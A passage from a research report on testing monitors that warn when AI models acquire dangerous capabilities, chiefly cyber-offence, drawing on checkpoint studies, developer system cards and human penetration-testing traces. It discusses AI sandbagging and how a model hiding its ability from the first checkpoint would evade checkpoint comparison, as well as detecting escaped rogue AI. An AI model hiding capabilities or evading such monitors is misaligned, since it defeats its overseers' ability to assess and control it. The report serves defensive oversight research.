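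Howe then designed a language to make the rule give false alarms. In this language, the token before the current one also helped to predict the next token, so a previous-token head was useful even without repetition. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction could not form.

The repaired rule raises an alarm only when the same evaluation shows that the previous-token head has formed and the model has begun to copy. Neither sign was reliable alone. In the trap language, early copying behaviour by itself set off a temporary false alarm in two of ten runs that later acquired induction. In the original language, it did not help predict when induction would arrive.

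| Alarm signal | Language | Rank correlation | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Original | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 10 |
| Previous-token head | Trap | not reported | not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Both signs together | Trap | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
| Early rise of the induction head | Trap | 0.988 | 550 | none |

The combined rule also raised no alarms in the original language's ten runs without repetition. Across all the experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 manufactured negatives when the rule suits the language. Even if all 33 were independent and equally difficult, this would only show that the false-alarm rate is below 8.7%. Showing that it is below Howe's 5% limit would take 59 negatives without an alarm. The one-layer models are also very easy cases.

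The trap probably also exists for real capabilities. Reading source code closely is a precursor to finding security flaws, but it also helps with fixing ordinary bugs. A monitor that detected this skill might flag every good programming model, including models that never learn to write an exploit. The tester would discover this only if the negatives included models that program well but lack hacking skill.

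Such negatives are harder to make at a realistic scale. In an artificial language, Howe could remove every repeated passage, but a developer who filters hacking material from a large model's training data can't be sure that the model won't work out the skill from ordinary programming material. Filtering did not fully work for Evo 2, so a filtered model needs testing before it can count as a negative.

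### When the training recipe changes

Howe's fixed interval of 825 to 1,125 steps held for a wider model and a new language, but not when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size, the amount of data per step, made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, far outside the interval.

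The ratio between the two dates was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, with a range from 73.9% to 89.8%. Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and so turned it into a new rule and tested it blind. The rule predicts that the event will come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step. It was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate, which gives a lower bound of 0.55 on its success rate.

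The ratio rule is much less precise than the fixed rule. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule predicts an event between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the ratio rule predicts one between steps 6,105 and 7,480. The second interval is more than four times as wide and covers most of the range in which induction arrived in the original 30 runs. In that setting, the ratio rule gives a developer little information beyond the constant guess. But it can still work when the recipe changes and the old arrival times no longer apply.

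Howe found a similar trade-off in 466 earlier runs on grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. The monitor with the best control of false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. When Howe changed how the models trained, the monitor lost this advantage because the changes disrupted the signals that prevented false alarms. A simpler probe kept working but was more prone to false alarms. Another probe, which needed no labels, appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed a planned confirmation. It had mostly been detecting the changes to training instead of the approach of the capability.

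These failures matter for frontier models because developers change their training recipes between generations and often within a run. Developers would need to recheck a monitor calibrated on one model's checkpoints after every such change, and they may have only one run of the new recipe to check it on.

### The precursor in public models

Howe also looked for this sequence in models trained by other people. In five Pythia models, the previous-token head was already present after 1.07 billion tokens, while the copy advantage was close to zero. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage was far above the criterion. The precursor also came first in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo-2, it was present without induction after 1 billion tokens, and induction had appeared by the next checkpoint in the comparison, at 21 billion tokens.

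The order of events is the same in all seven models, but the checkpoints are too far apart to give precise lead times. All five Pythia models acquired induction between the same two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. Howe reads this as support for earlier research suggesting that training settings determine when induction appears. But no checkpoints exist between those two, so the models could have acquired it almost 500 steps apart. For OLMo-2, the uncertainty is 20 billion tokens. The early series for the 1B model has a checkpoint about every 2 billion tokens, so a tester could narrow this considerably.

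The smallest of the five Pythia models later lost part of the skill. Its score for induction heads fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A search that repeatedly halves the range of checkpoints can go wrong in such a run, because it assumes a capability stays once it has arrived. Baherwani and colleagues checked this assumption for their own tasks and found it held.

Howe's study shows that a capability's arrival can be forecast in at least one simple case. Its blind tests and reported failures make this result more credible than a single successful correlation would. But the study is one author's preprint about one elementary skill in tiny models, and the public record of predictions is in Howe's own repository, which no outside body oversees. Most importantly, researchers already knew how induction works and which part of the mechanism forms first. Nobody has a comparable account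 of how a model learns to break into a hardened browser, so a developer would not know which internal signal to watch. Howe says the same about most capabilities of concern.

Replication would need little hardware, because all the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. A useful next step would be to choose a skill whose mechanism is unknown, search for a precursor in half of the runs, and test that precursor blind on the other half.

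### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

There is little public evidence about checkpoints of the most capable models. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier checkpoint.

Chance could easily explain this difference. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* = 0.37). AISI would need a little over 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

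These results also do not show when the ability to complete the attack at all emerged, because both checkpoints had it. If the criterion were a success rate of at least 50%, it would be uncertain whether either checkpoint met it, because both 95% confidence intervals include 50%. The intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems, is a better candidate. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts. But if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, its failures rule out only success rates above 26%, and Fisher's test comparing the two checkpoints gives *p* = 0.21. The earlier checkpoint might therefore have the skill that the newer one clearly has, but with a lower success rate.

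Other tests suggest that the newer version was stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that some people had doubted the model's abilities because they had seen results from the early version.

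A monitor's result on a checkpoint tested before release may not hold for the version that the public gets, even if both have the same name. AISI does not say how much training separates the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, so we can't use them to tell how much warning a monitor would give.

### What developers report about earlier checkpoints

Developers test their models during training but publish little of what they find. According to its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic evaluates several snapshots and considers trends during training when it assesses risk. Unless the card states otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) likewise describes safety evaluations throughout training but gives results mainly for the final version. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, but two checkpoints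 can show the arrival of each capability at most once.

The Mythos Preview card describes one alarm during training. Early signs suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, so Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review of its behaviour before wide internal use. That use began on 24 February, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The card does not define the signs or state when any capability arrived, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much lead time the signs gave.

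Checkpoints can also help reveal sandbagging. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic manually examined cases where the model's scores fell sharply from earlier to later checkpoints. A sharp fall could mean that the model had lost a skill, had started to refuse, or was hiding what it could do. Anthropic also had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests, some from two partly trained snapshots, and found no explicit sandbagging. Comparing checkpoints can reveal a drop in scores that tests of the finished model alone would miss, but it can't detect a model that hid its ability from the first checkpoint onwards.

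Developers could do more with the checkpoints they already have. If GPT-6 Astra did reach the Critical threshold and OpenAI kept its training checkpoints, those checkpoints presumably include the point where the model crossed the target threshold itself. OpenAI could run a monitor built from older models on the checkpoints in order and see whether it raised the alarm in time.

Labelling the checkpoints would be slow. Astra's browser exploit took 41 hours in total, and one failed attempt would not be enough to label a checkpoint negative. If the criterion is a 50% success rate, a checkpoint has to fail five times in a row before the tester can reject that rate with 95% confidence, which could take 205 hours. Searching 154 checkpoints by repeated halving would require labels for about eight of them. Pretraining checkpoints would also need further training before they could follow instructions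 and work as agents, and the amount of that training would affect when the capability appears to arrive.

A cheaper plan is to use an automatically scored test, such as OpenAI's set of recent browser-engine flaws, to date the capability's arrival, and to run the full attack only on the few checkpoints around that date. A criterion of 25% would fall between Sol's and Astra's scores on that set. Dating the same event in the training runs of several models, including other companies' models, would allow the monitor to be tested more than once.

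## Traces of human expert attackers

A developer's checkpoints can't show more skill than its best model has, but some people can already do what the thresholds describe. Anthropic defines CB-2 by comparison with scarce human experts, and people were finding unknown flaws in browsers long before any model could. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's or a person's work on a task. If a monitor is given the trace of an expert's successful attack, and nothing in it identifies the attacker, the monitor should report expert ability. If it reports a beginner's ability, the tester can count that as a miss, because they know the attacker was an expert.

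### What a human trace contains

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set ten professionals and several AI agents to work on the same university network. Each professional used a supplied Linux machine that recorded the screen, every terminal command with its output, the active window and the network connections. The professionals also used a special command to type short notes, in which they were told to explain why they were pursuing a target and how they were approaching it. These notes are the closest thing in the recording to an agent's written reasoning.

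The notes are sparse. In a published excerpt, a participant labelled P2 started one network scan and then another four and a half minutes later. P2 noted that a directory server looked less interesting but was worth investigating later. About 24 minutes after the first scan, P2 was unsure whether a test message had got through a mail server. After similar scans, one of the AI agents wrote a formatted report with headings in capital letters, in which it declared its mission successful and listed targets for immediate exploitation. A monitor that mistook confident language for skill would rate the agent above P2, who finished third of the 15 ranked entrants, just behind the best agent.

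These recordings are hard to obtain. Lin and colleagues published the agent's code, a list of every finding with its scores, and excerpts like the one above. They mention a release of "study artifacts", but they say in their ethics statement that they keep the recordings on access-controlled servers and will delete them after a retention period.

Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, released traces from their three experiments, with 19 skilled attackers in the first and 20 in each of the others. Each attacker spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network of about 40 machines. The release includes keystrokes, command histories, the attackers' notes, and questionnaires about the techniques they intended to use and the ones they used.

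The second experiment is the best for testing a monitor. In the other two, the researchers planted bait to trigger errors of judgement, such as memorably named files with no strategic value. A monitor that gave a low rating to an expert who had spent the afternoon on such files might be judging the work correctly. The second experiment had no bait, and its hourly questionnaires also covered the attackers' reasoning.

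An agent's transcript normally contains both its commands and the computer's output, but a human attacker's command history contains only the commands. The tester could recover some of the output from captured network traffic, which Beltz and colleagues supply on request for that experiment. Recordings from the defender's side would need more reconstruction. *End-To-End Anomaly Detection for Identifying Malicious Cyber Behavior through NLP-Based Log Embeddings* (2021) uses a dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a human team attacked a network for three days. The dataset has over 17 billion logged events from about 500 machines and timestamped notes on the attacks. The logs mostly show what happened on the machines, so a tester would have to infer much of what the attackers did at their keyboards.

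### Making a human trace look like an agent's transcript

A monitor built for agents takes as input a series of actions and results, often with reasoning in between. The tester can convert a recording of a human attacker into roughly that form.

| Human recording | Converted transcript |
|---|---|
| Typed command and its output | Tool call and its result |
| Clicks and text in a browser | Written description of each action and what appeared |
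| Notes on the attacker's thinking | Short messages, placed where the attacker wrote them |
| Typing errors, pauses and breaks | Removed |
| Names, usernames and other personal details | Replaced with neutral ones |

Browser work is the hardest part to convert because someone has to watch the video and describe it. The description should state only what the attacker did and what the screen showed. If it also explains why a click was clever, the monitor's input will include the describer's expertise.

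Recording experts as they think aloud would be a better way to capture the missing reasoning than having a language model fill it in, although talking may change how the experts work. The model would have access to the attack's outcome, so its invented reasoning might look more purposeful than the expert's real thinking. The reasoning would also reflect the model's own style and skill. A trace completed this way would be a constructed positive, with the drawbacks of other imitations.

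The conversion removes evidence, so the tester should measure its effect by converting transcripts from capable models in the same way, cutting their reasoning down to a few short notes and removing their formatting. METR did something similar when it edited its natural and benign transcripts in the same way as its constructed ones. Suppose a monitor flags 18 of 20 capable models from their original transcripts, 12 of the same 20 after conversion, and 12 of 20 human experts. The monitor then does as well on the experts as on the models when both are in the same form, and the drop from 18 to 12 comes from the conversion.

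### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a live network

Lin and colleagues at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI used a real computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They asked each professional to work for at least ten hours. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that gives tasks to sub-agents and a module that checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

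Each valid finding earns points for difficulty and severity. It gets a detection score for how hard the flaw was to discover and an exploit score for how hard it was to use, each from 1 to 10. If the attacker exploited the flaw, its complexity is the sum of the two scores. If the attacker only verified the flaw, its complexity is the detection score minus 0.2 times the exploit score. Severity then adds 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational.

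For example, a server that still had its factory password scored 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation, and its critical rating added 8, so logging in earned 14 points. A critical flaw that scored 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation would earn 18 points if exploited, but only 2 − 1.6 + 8 = 8.4 if verified but not exploited. An attacker could therefore earn more for exploiting an easy flaw than for verifying one that was hard to exploit.

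| Entrant | Submissions | Valid | Complexity | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 100% | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| P2 | 8 | 100% | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 | 100% | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| P7, the lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |
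| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, an existing agent framework, so an agent's result depends heavily on the software around the model. Two other frameworks refused the task, a third stalled early, and none of the three found anything. The ranking is weak evidence about how today's agents compare with people, because the models date from 2025 and the sample was too small for statistical tests.

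The total score is a poor label for a tester to use. P2's complexity score equals the sum of the detection and exploit scores for all eight findings, so P2 must have exploited every one. By the same arithmetic, P4 exploited at most three of 13 findings, many of which were outdated software with published flaws. The two totals differ by only 4.2 points, but P2's trace is much better evidence of skill at exploitation.

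### When an expert's trace shows little expertise

Every professional found at least one critical vulnerability, but "critical" here refers to the damage a flaw could do, not to OpenAI's Critical threshold. One such flaw let anyone access a Windows machine without a password, and it scored 1 out of 10 for difficulty of both detection and exploitation. No finding by any entrant scored above 6 for detection, on a scale where 8 requires a complex custom program or a chain of several flaws and 10 requires the resources of a state.

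The participants may well have been capable of more than their traces show, since four had previously found critical flaws in software with at least 500,000 users. But a trace of an expert spending ten hours logging in with factory passwords is evidence only of that ability. A monitor's rating far below OpenAI's Critical level would be correct for that trace, and a tester who had labelled the trace by the expert's reputation would wrongly record the rating as a miss.

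The tester should therefore label a trace by the hardest thing the person demonstrably did in it. The recording also has to cover the work that led to the result. P1, the overall winner, did a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the machine that made the recordings, so the trace of the best performance is missing that early work.

Traces at the level of OpenAI's Critical threshold would have to come from people attacking hardened targets, which can take months. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training exercise for network defenders in which expert attackers spent up to 30 person-months preparing two routes of attack. A complete record of such a project would be very long and would come from several people, and much of their thinking would be in their conversations.

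### How people and agents work differently

The professionals in the Stanford comparison made far fewer false reports than ARTEMIS. In the published list, one of their 71 submissions was invalid and another was a duplicate. Of the 22 submissions from the two versions of ARTEMIS, six were invalid and one was a duplicate. In one case, the server returned a success code and ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked. But the server had redirected it to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

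Graphical interfaces helped the people in one case and hindered them in another. Eight of the ten found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, while ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, reported minor faults on the same system and moved on. But no human broke into an older server whose encryption modern browsers reject, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A tester who converted only the terminal logs would lose the part of the human traces that shows the Windows attack.

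The agents and professionals also worked for different lengths of time. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that only ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours, and only one human was after eight. The coding agent Codex stopped after 17 minutes. ARTEMIS also ran up to eight sub-agents at once. It investigated a directory server as soon as a scan revealed it, whereas P2 noted a similar server and never returned to it. Time spent typing did not correlate with success among the professionals, so a monitor should not treat long activity as a sign of skill.

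Tung and colleagues, who work for the Singapore Armed Forces, ran two agent programs, Cochise and OpenHands, three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a network with 46 machines. Both programs surveyed the network well, but neither spread from one machine to another. The researchers then identified three ways in which the agents' decisions differed from those of a skilled attacker.

| Typical expert | Agent | Example |
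|---|---|---|
| Tests when uncertain | Assumes that an attack will fail | Cochise rejected attacks because of version numbers, without trying them |
| Looks broadly before committing | Focuses narrowly | OpenHands scanned only one internal part of the network |
| Prepares for likely problems | Reacts to them | OpenHands lost its connection eight times and repeated the break-in each time |

The researchers based the expert column on their own experience, since they did not record people attacking the same network. They also compared skilled humans with agents that had failed, so the contrasts may reflect skill more than a difference between people and machines. Lin and colleagues saw a similar contrast among their professionals, the best of whom combined automated scans with careful checks by hand, while the weaker ones relied too much on their tools and missed opportunities.

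If the experts' testing, breadth and preparation come with skill, strong models should show them too, and a monitor could look for them in both human and AI traces. If they are human habits, a monitor that learned them from people would underrate a dangerous model that works differently. Transcripts from Mythos Preview, a newer model that can take over a simulated network, could help settle this by showing whether it still makes untested assumptions, focuses narrowly and reacts instead of preparing.

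### Whether human and AI attackers can be told apart

Specialists disagree about how well technical traces distinguish AI agents from human attackers. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that had escaped human control. One software engineer said it would be "futile" to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces, because both increasingly use the same devices and channels, and recommended treating agents like human attackers. A machine-learning engineer thought that agents might have recognisable habits, such as preferring certain web domains or putting emojis in odd places.

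Three other interviewees assessed possible signs in more detail, and all doubted that timing was reliable, since an agent's timing may resemble a person's. They saw little difference in small decisions, such as how an attacker responds to a blocked connection. They had more confidence in signs found in what the attacker produces. One said that people tend to do the minimum, while an AI might disguise an entire program where a person would alter one function. Another sign was very high skill applied to a trivial goal.

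These opinions are forecasts. When the paper appeared in June 2026, no one had confirmed a fully autonomous attack by a rogue AI, and one interviewee said that security teams do not record whether an attacker used AI. The Stanford comparison only partly supports the idea that agents are excessively thorough. ARTEMIS searched widely, but it often submitted a finding and moved on when the best humans would have looked deeper.

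The engineer who saw no point in looking for differences was also considering an outside observer with access to network traffic or the attacker's device. A capability monitor has the whole transcript, where P2's terse notes and the agent's capitalised report are easy to tell apart. It would help testing if the engineer were right about converted traces, because a monitor could then hardly treat people and agents differently because of their style. A tester can check this by asking a separate model to guess which converted traces came from humans.

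How similar AI and human attacks appear also depends on how detailed the comparison is. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told agents to act as five known state-linked hacking groups. In ten experiments, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the documented profile of the assigned group. This suggests that a list of techniques does not separate AI work from human work very well. However, the agents had the profiles in their instructions, so the result does not show how they would behave by default. Such lists are also coarse, since the same label, "stealing credentials", can cover both reading a password from a public file and breaking into a protected system.

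### Ordinary users as stand-in intruders

Researchers in intrusion detection have tried human stand-ins before. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, wanted to compare ways of detecting masqueraders, people who use someone else's computer account. They had little hope of obtaining real cases, because some intrusions go undetected and organisations are reluctant to publish the ones they find.

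The researchers recorded the first 15,000 commands of about 70 users. They chose 50 users at random as victims and used the other 20 as intruders. They divided each victim's commands into blocks of 100, left the first 50 blocks free of intruder commands so that each detection method could learn the victim's habits, and inserted blocks from the intruders among the next 100 blocks.

A masquerade had a 1% chance of beginning after a clean block and, once begun, an 80% chance of continuing into the next block. The average masquerade therefore lasted 1/0.2 = 5 blocks, and masquerades made up about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or just under 5%, of the test data. The investigators ran their six methods without knowing where the masquerades were.

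Schonlau and colleagues called this a worst case because a real intruder would probably do something unusual, which is easier to notice than a colleague's ordinary work. Using ordinary users also meant they didn't have to guess how intruders behave. The same two arguments support using natural surrogates for capability.

None of the 20 users was attacking anything. Detecting them shows that a method can recognise a change of user, which is only part of recognising an intrusion. A real masquerader who stuck to the victim's usual commands could also be harder to detect than a colleague with a different job. The claim that the stand-ins were the worst case was plausible, but nobody could test it on this data because it contained no real masquerades.

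A monitor could also succeed on this dataset by recognising individuals, because almost half of the distinct commands in the training data were each run by only one user. Those commands help to detect whether someone else is at the keyboard, but they would be misleading in a capability test. The tester should therefore exclude from the test anyone whose traces helped to build the monitor, as with models and probes.

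The data were also limited because the researchers, for privacy, recorded the name of each command but not its arguments. A command to read a file therefore looked the same whether the file held a shopping list or passwords. Maxion and Townsend, in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, extended the experiments and complained that most reports in the field did not explain what caused detection errors. Anyone who tests a capability monitor on human traces should look for the cause of each miss, since the monitor may have misjudged the skill or the conversion may have removed the evidence of it.

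### Reasons for and against trusting the result

Human traces have another advantage besides the attackers' level of skill. The experts learned their skills separately, so the cases are more independent than successive models from one company. If a monitor correctly flagged all 20 attackers in the second experiment by Beltz and colleagues, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity would be 0.86. That bound would apply only to human experts of that kind, and the tester would first have to check what each of them had achieved.

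Human traces contain little reasoning text, and removing the reasoning from agents' transcripts made judges much less accurate in cybersecurity. Human traces may therefore be a conservative test, since a monitor that can recognise an expert from commands and a few notes should do better with a dangerous model that also writes out its reasoning. This is plausible when the monitor can interpret that kind of reasoning, but it was wrong for the first reasoning models in maths, whose unfamiliar reasoning seemed to mislead the judge.

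Traces from human experts also can't show methods beyond the human range. Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents in OpenAI's tests, and no person works like that. A model might combine knowledge from more fields than any one expert has mastered, or try thousands of approaches that a person would abandon as too tedious. Its mix of familiar and new methods could therefore differ greatly from the experts', and that difference alone can lower a monitor's sensitivity.

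This limitation is less serious if the developer wants an alarm when a model reaches the level of a human expert, because human traces can then test the monitor at about the right level of skill. It becomes serious if a new model jumps far past that level. A monitor that recognises a competent break-in by one person over two days may fail to recognise one that 64 agents complete in an hour.

A low rating for the experts could mean that the monitor can't recognise advanced attacks, or only that it can't interpret traces produced by humans. A high rating could mean that it recognises skill, or that it rates any terse, unusual trace as expert work. Testing more experts would not show which explanation is correct.

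### Novices and experts beside weak and strong models

Adding human novices would separate them. The tester gives the same tasks to four groups (weak models, strong models, novices and experts), converts all the traces the same way, and runs the monitor without revealing who produced each trace. The table shows the share of each group that three invented monitors would flag.

| | Weak models | Strong models | Novices | Experts |
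|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 10% | 90% | 15% | 85% |
| Monitor B | 10% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Monitor C | 10% | 90% | 5% | 20% |

All three monitors look equally good on models. If the tester had added only experts, A and B would still look the same. Adding novices shows that A flags experts 70 percentage points more often than novices, while B's gap is only five points because it flags almost every human. C has a gap of 15 points and misses most experts, so it seems to rely on signs of skill that only models leave. It might still work on a dangerous model that leaves the same signs, but human traces can't provide evidence of that.

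The test needs some tasks that every group can complete. Otherwise experts and strong models will succeed more often, and the monitor could get perfect results by checking who succeeded. The tester should compare successful traces on the same task, as the researchers did with pairwise judging. Most of the professionals and both versions of ARTEMIS found at least one factory password in the Stanford network, which makes their traces easy to compare, but logging in leaves little room to show skill. Medium-difficulty tasks with several possible solutions that differ in quality would be better. The hardest tasks, which only experts and the strongest models can complete, would need a separate analysis.

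Participants should also work without AI assistants. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested that mixed human and AI work may become the normal way to carry out attacks. A novice with a strong assistant could then produce an expert-level trace, and the label "novice" would be a poor measure of the skill in it.

Small groups are enough to reveal a large difference. If the monitor flags eight of ten experts and one of ten novices, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). If it flags eight experts and five novices, the probability is 35%, and the tester would need more people. Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000, so ten experts and ten novices would cost $40,000 in fees at that rate. Running the models would probably cost much less, since the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for its full 16 hours.

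The same traces could also show whether the contrasts Tung and colleagues described are signs of skill. Graders who don't know which group a trace came from would record how often the attacker tested an uncertain idea, looked at other targets before committing, and prepared for a likely failure. If experts and strong models do these things more often than novices and weak models, testers have good reason to make the monitor look for them. If experts do them and strong models don't, testers should remove them from the monitor's instructions before using it on a new model.
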